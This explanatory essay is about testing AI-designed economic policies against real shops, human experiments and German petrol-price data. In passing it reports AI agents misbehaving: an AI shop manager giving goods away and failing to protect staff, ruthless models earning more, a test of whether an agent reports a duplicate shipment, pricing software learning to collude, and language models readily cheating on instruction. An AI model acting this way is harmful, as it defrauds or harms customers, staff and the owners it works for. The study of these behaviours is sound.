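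Human safeguards could hide ruthless conduct by an AI running a real shop. Andon Labs reviewed purchases and some emails in advance, and its interventions over employment law show that Luna did not reliably protect its staff. But many of the recorded interventions made the agents less generous. People reminded them about profit, questioned the happy hour and brought up the late employee. Without these interventions, the agents in the real shops would probably have given away even more.

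etailment reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson welcomes Luna's friendliness towards employees but says that more ruthless models were more profitable in tests. Those tests do not show that ruthlessness would pay at Andon Market. The shop's main problem is a lack of customers, and harsher treatment of staff or suppliers would do little to bring them in.

### What a fair comparison would need

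A fair comparison would run the same model, with the same prompt, tools and memory, in a real shop and a simulated copy of it. The copy would need the shop's actual rent, wages and AI fees, and customers who can argue. Language models could play these customers, starting from real Slack conversations with the names removed. The researcher should use the same safeguards in both settings and record what the agent tried to do before anyone stopped it, so that the sale of MacBooks for $5 would count as a failure even though no order went out.

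The real shop and its simulated copy should also present the same temptations. A cooperating supplier could deliver a duplicate shipment to the real shop to see whether the agent reports it, as Andon Labs did in effect with Grok 4.7 in Vending-Bench. The simulation could in turn send its manager a series of messages from an employee who is running late. The researcher could then compare how often the model does the same thing in each setting, which is more informative than comparing a profit from one with an anecdote from the other.

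If a model granted 80% of doubtful refund requests in a real shop and 50% in the simulation, about 40 requests in each setting would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The requests would have to be largely independent, which they would not be if they came from colleagues who shared their tricks on Slack. Changing the model from week to week in random order would help separate the model's effect from the effects of the season and the shop's novelty.

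More real businesses may soon be available for such tests. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent for running whole companies, and opened a waiting list for outside organisations. Their results would be much easier to interpret if the organisations also published a record of every time a person intervened.

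## Testing simulated findings on people and on market data

Andon Labs could test its simulated shops by opening real ones, but no government would give researchers control of its tax system. Some researchers have instead paid people to play small economic games under rules that an AI designed, and others have searched the records of a real market for the effects of pricing software.

### People under the AI Economist's taxes

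In 2020, Zheng and colleagues had people play the AI Economist's game of wood, stone and houses. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in groups of four. Each session had four five-minute games, one under each of four tax schedules in random order: no taxes, the American rates, the Saez formula and a fixed schedule from the AI Economist. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that rose with their utility. They earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

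Participants played a different version of the game from the agents. They could not trade, because Zheng and colleagues found no trading screen people could use well enough. Walking and gathering took no effort, while building a house took 50% more than it had for the agents. The screen showed how many more houses would be worth building that year. People still produced less than the agents, so the researchers divided the income thresholds of the tax brackets by three. Otherwise few participants would have reached the upper brackets.

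Among AI agents, the learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality times productivity. Among people, average scores on this measure ranged from 855 to 1,179 across the four schedules, and the learned taxes were significantly better than no taxes but not significantly better than the other two schedules. On a measure of utility that gives poorer participants more weight, the learned taxes scored 42, significantly higher than each of the other three schedules, which scored between 24 and 37.

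Exclusions and small samples make these results less secure than they look. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, aiming to remove games in which somebody had lost their connection or never moved. But the taxes were partly meant to raise output. A tax that discouraged people from building would also produce low-output games, and excluding them would hide its failure. The weighted-utility result comes from 68 games, which is only 17 groups even before exclusions.

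The ban on trade matters most for the comparison with the Saez formula. Zheng and colleagues attribute the formula's poor performance in simulation to its neglect of trade. This game had no trade, so the tie between the two schedules neither confirms nor refutes that explanation.

Some people also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The agents never learned to do this, perhaps because they could trade and so profit from their neighbours' work. Zheng and colleagues think people blocked each other partly because they could not trade, but also suspect that people tend to assume keeping resources from others is a good strategy. A designer trained only on agents that never block others is not rewarded for guarding against it.

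### A sharing rule put to a vote

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked people to play a game under the AI's rule and then vote on it. In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. If the shares are equal, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they pay in, so each player gains by paying nothing, although the group does best when everyone pays.

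Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and all four put everything into the fund. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6, and three familiar rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 16 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins paid in | 6.4 | 6.4 |

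The last rule, which Koster and colleagues call liberal egalitarian, rewards the poorer players for giving all they have. But the richer player gets back only 6.4 coins for contributing 10, and would do better to keep the 10. If the richer player keeps them, each poorer player's share falls to 3.2 coins. In the experiments, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

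To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues recorded how people played, then trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes. They used reinforcement learning to train an AI to design a rule that would win these imitators' votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a final paid round. The chance of getting each rule equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

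| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction paid in | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People trained to divide the fund | 63.3% |

The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contributed less than about half their coins got almost nothing back. This penalty seems to have won votes overall, but not under the greatest inequality, where only 47.4% preferred the AI's rule to the liberal egalitarian one.

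The figure for human dividers comes from the study's preprint. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. These dividers rewarded poorer players too little for generous contributions. They had far less practice than the AI, so although the result shows that the AI found a popular rule, people might also find one with more practice.

The self-interested simulated players matter most here because the AI Economist relies on the same kind. When all four people started with equal coins, the rule trained on such players was about as popular as the one trained on players that imitated people. When they started with unequal coins, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer people. The richer one soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the other three. Koster and colleagues conclude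 that human data may be crucial for designing such rules. The experiment supports this for unequal groups, but it replaced the simulated players' contributions and votes together, so it cannot show which of the two led to the poor rule.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a designer that maximises votes may also treat minorities badly. In this game, the richer player could protect themselves by refusing to contribute. A minority without that power would have to rely on a limit built into the objective.

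### A shared pool that can run dry

The same group later tested a harder problem in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). A manager hands out coins from a pool of 200 to four players. Each player chooses how many to keep, and the coins they return grow by 40%. The game ends early if the pool runs out. The AI manager's objective was to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game, so it needed them to continue returning coins.

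Simple rules failed because they were either too lenient or too harsh towards players who returned nothing. Equal handouts let players keep everything they received while relying on others to refill the pool, which usually emptied it. Handouts in proportion to each player's last return permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing. Under that rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. The AI excluded such players for only a few rounds and then made them a generous offer. With the AI, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and the Gini index of their earnings fell from just under 0.4 to just over 0.2.

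Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the AI's:

handout to player *i* = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (player *i*'s share of the last returns)

where *R* is the pool and *w* = (*R*/200)^22. With a full pool, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 coins, *w* is already down to 0.32, and at 150 it is almost zero, so players receive coins nearly in proportion to what they returned.

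The simulated players had been trained on human play under other rules, so this rule was a real test of them. They predicted that the simple rule would do about as well as the AI, and with real people it did. This is better evidence for the simulation than a close match with the games used to train it, because a simulation has to predict the effects of new policies.

Players clearly preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand, even when compared with a retrained AI that earned them more. Some of this preference may be due to the explanations they read. The simple rule's explanation described how it worked, while the AI's was deliberately vague and described only its goal. All participants came from the UK and USA, and the researchers do not claim that the findings hold in more complex settings.

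### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, software learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, so researchers and competing software can both track them closely.

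No public record shows which stations bought the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, explain in a summary with the same title that they inferred it from four pricing habits: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each habit, a statistical test found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when sellers were promoting the software.

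Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station whose nearest rival had just closed might have both higher margins and more money for software. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may have subsidised the software. This method works only if headquarters did not make another change that raised margins at the same time.

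| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopters | About 15% higher |
| Stations with no local rival | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, only some adopting | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopting | Almost 40% higher than where none adopted |

The margin is the difference between a station's price and its costs, so the price drivers paid rose by a much smaller percentage. A station that made 8 cents on a litre priced at €1.40 would make 1.2 cents more after a 15% rise in its margin. In an earlier working paper, Assad estimated that margins rose 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the pattern.

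The software probably worked by weakening competition, because margins did not rise at stations with no rival, which should benefit from better demand forecasts as much as any other station. Where all stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

A price cut can be pointless if rivals respond quickly. Suppose a station sells 100 litres an hour at a profit of 10 cents a litre. If it cuts its price by one cent, it sells 130 litres an hour and its hourly profit rises from €10 to €11.70. Once its rival matches the cut, it sells 100 litres an hour again and makes €9. The station gains €40.80 before its profit falls if the rival takes a day to respond, but only 14 cents if the rival takes five minutes.

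This matches the simulations' main finding, that pricing software can raise margins when rivals all use it. It also weakens the objection that such software would take years to learn, because its sellers say it starts by training on past data. But Assad and colleagues could not force a station to cut its price and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues did. They also could not see whether competing stations used the same program. If so, the program might have coordinated prices by combining data from several stations, which is different from separate programs learning to punish one another. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

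### Language models in place of people

Koster and colleagues needed thousands of paid players. Using language models in place of people would be much cheaper, but the models can behave differently from people. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested, for example, were far more willing than people to cheat when told to, so a simulated firm staffed by them would exaggerate how easily an owner could get real employees to hide income.

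Models can also be wrong about ordinary spending. If a government gave every household $1,000, Regmi and colleagues' simulated households in Pokhara would each spend only $30 to $40 of it, while real households would typically spend $200 to $500.

Familiar experiments are a weak test of a language model. Economists have studied the common-fund game for decades, and a model's training data probably includes the finding that contributions fall when everyone gets an equal share. If simulated players reproduce that fall, they may only be repeating the published result. Researchers would learn more by changing the number of coins, the growth rate and the sharing rule, then running the new game with people and models at the same time.

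The comparison should cover the spread of behaviour as well as the average. If half the people in a group pay in everything and the other half pay nothing, a model that always pays in half matches the average but leaves out the free riders whom the AI's rule had to discourage. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison for each new model, since the results in Pokhara depended on the model used.

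### Agents that adapt and the Lucas critique

Zheng and colleagues argue that their simulation addresses the Lucas critique because its taxpayers adapt to policy. They also defend the assumption that these taxpayers are rational, on the grounds that taxes involve high stakes and recur every year, so people have both a reason and an opportunity to learn. But they do not intend their conclusions for real-world use, and in 2020 they declined to endorse even the tax schedule that had performed well in tests with people.

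Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep mechanism design* that the results are valid only to the extent that the model is plausible and fits the data reliably. They point out that the AI Economist, which their co-author David Parkes also worked on, originally set tax rates above 50% at every level of income and as high as 80% for lower incomes, which few governments would consider. The rates are this high partly because the population is tiny, so each agent's rebate returns a sizeable share of its own tax.

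The vote on sharing rules counts against assuming rational players, but not decisively. Participants could earn at most £8 and played only ten rounds under each rule, while taxpayers have much more at stake and years to learn. Practice did change behaviour in the shared-pool game, where groups that played three games in a row kept more under the AI's rule as they gained experience of it, and less under the proportional rule.

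Training agents to imitate people instead brings back the original form of Lucas's problem, because the agents learn habits that people formed under old rules. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of telephones, which few people want until enough others have one. Data from before that point would not show how quickly demand grows afterwards. Agents that pursue their own gain could respond to the change, but only if the researcher has given them the right preferences. Past behaviour may not reveal those preferences either, because people rarely make the choices that would distinguish one set from another.

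Alternating between simulation and experiment can reduce the problem. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a project in which researchers started with a random sharing rule, recorded people's votes, trained imitators on those votes and used the imitators to design a better rule. New participants then played under that rule, and the researchers trained the next imitators on their behaviour. After about seven cycles, this process produced a rule that was more popular than strong alternatives devised by people. This is practical for a twenty-minute game but not for a national tax, where each cycle would take years.

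### A tax that is best in one economy and harmful in another

A small calculation shows how much can depend on one assumption. Take the four agents who earn 10, 20, 40 and 130 coins without taxes, and suppose a flat tax pays for an equal rebate. If agents keep a share *k* of their income and the elasticity is *e*, total output is 200 × *k*^*e*. The tax shrinks every gap between agents to *k* times its size relative to output, so equality rises from 0.367 to 1 − 0.633*k*. The designer's score is therefore

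equality × productivity = 200 × *k*^*e* × (1 − 0.633*k*)

which is highest when *k* = *e* / (0.633 × (1 + *e*)). That gives a tax of 68% if the elasticity is 0.25 and 21% if it is 1.

| Tax rate | Score if elasticity is 0.25 | Score if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 73 |
| 21% | 94 | 79 |
| 40% | 109 | 74 |
| 68% | 120 | 51 |

A designer trained in the first economy would choose a 68% tax. In the second economy, that tax is much worse than no tax. More training in the first economy would not reveal the danger, because 68% is the best rate there. The range in this example is not unusual, as Tacchetti and colleagues note that optimal tax rates vary from about 20% to about 80% depending on the elasticity that economists assume.

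### Calibration and testing across simulators

Calibration, which means adjusting a simulation until it reproduces real data, helps only if the competing assumptions would produce different data. Suppose a worker earns 40 coins under a 30% tax. Without the tax, the worker would earn about 44 coins if the elasticity is 0.25 and about 57 if it is 1. A simulation with either elasticity can match the observed 40 coins, but under a 68% tax the worker would earn 33 coins in the first case and 18 in the second. Zheng and colleagues adjusted their agents' skills and effort costs to resemble American incomes in a single year, and data from one year cannot distinguish between such cases.

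Data from a period when taxes changed are more useful. If the tax had risen from 0% to 30%, an elasticity of 0.25 would predict a 9% fall in income, and an elasticity of 1 a 30% fall. The researcher should fit the simulation to some reforms and test its predictions on others not used in the fitting. A match with the past does not replace this test. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, a later version of the AI Economist reproduced how governments imposed and then relaxed strict Covid-19 restrictions. It also proposed a policy that it predicted would limit deaths without an undue loss of jobs, but matching past restrictions does not show what that policy would have done.

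When the data are consistent with several assumptions, researchers can test a policy under each of them. In the example, the 40% tax is best in neither economy but gets at least 91% of the highest score in both. That makes it a safer choice for a government that cannot tell which economy it has. The simulators should also differ in structure, for instance in whether workers can trade, save or move abroad. Hinterlang and Taenzer did something similar when they ran their central-bank rules through eleven other models. But agreement among simulators is weak evidence if they all leave out the same thing. For example, if nobody can hide income in any of them, they will all overstate what a high tax collects.

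Petrol prices offer an unusually good test. A researcher could first require simulated stations to reproduce the German pattern, in which margins are higher only where every local rival uses pricing software. The researcher could then use the simulation to predict the effect of a rule Germany introduced in 2026, which allows stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon (Rengier and Preetz, 2026, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*). ZEW's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) notes that in theory the rule could either lower or raise prices, because it may prevent opportunistic increases but also make rivals' prices easier to predict and coordinate.

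Austria has had a similar rule since 2011. Rengier and Preetz report that some studies found lower prices there, others found higher margins for oil companies, and a recent one found no significant effect. Germany publishes all stations' prices, but Austria publishes only the cheaper half, which gives stations a reason to undercut one another. A simulator that can explain the German market should therefore predict different results for the two countries, and researchers should record its predictions before they look at the prices.
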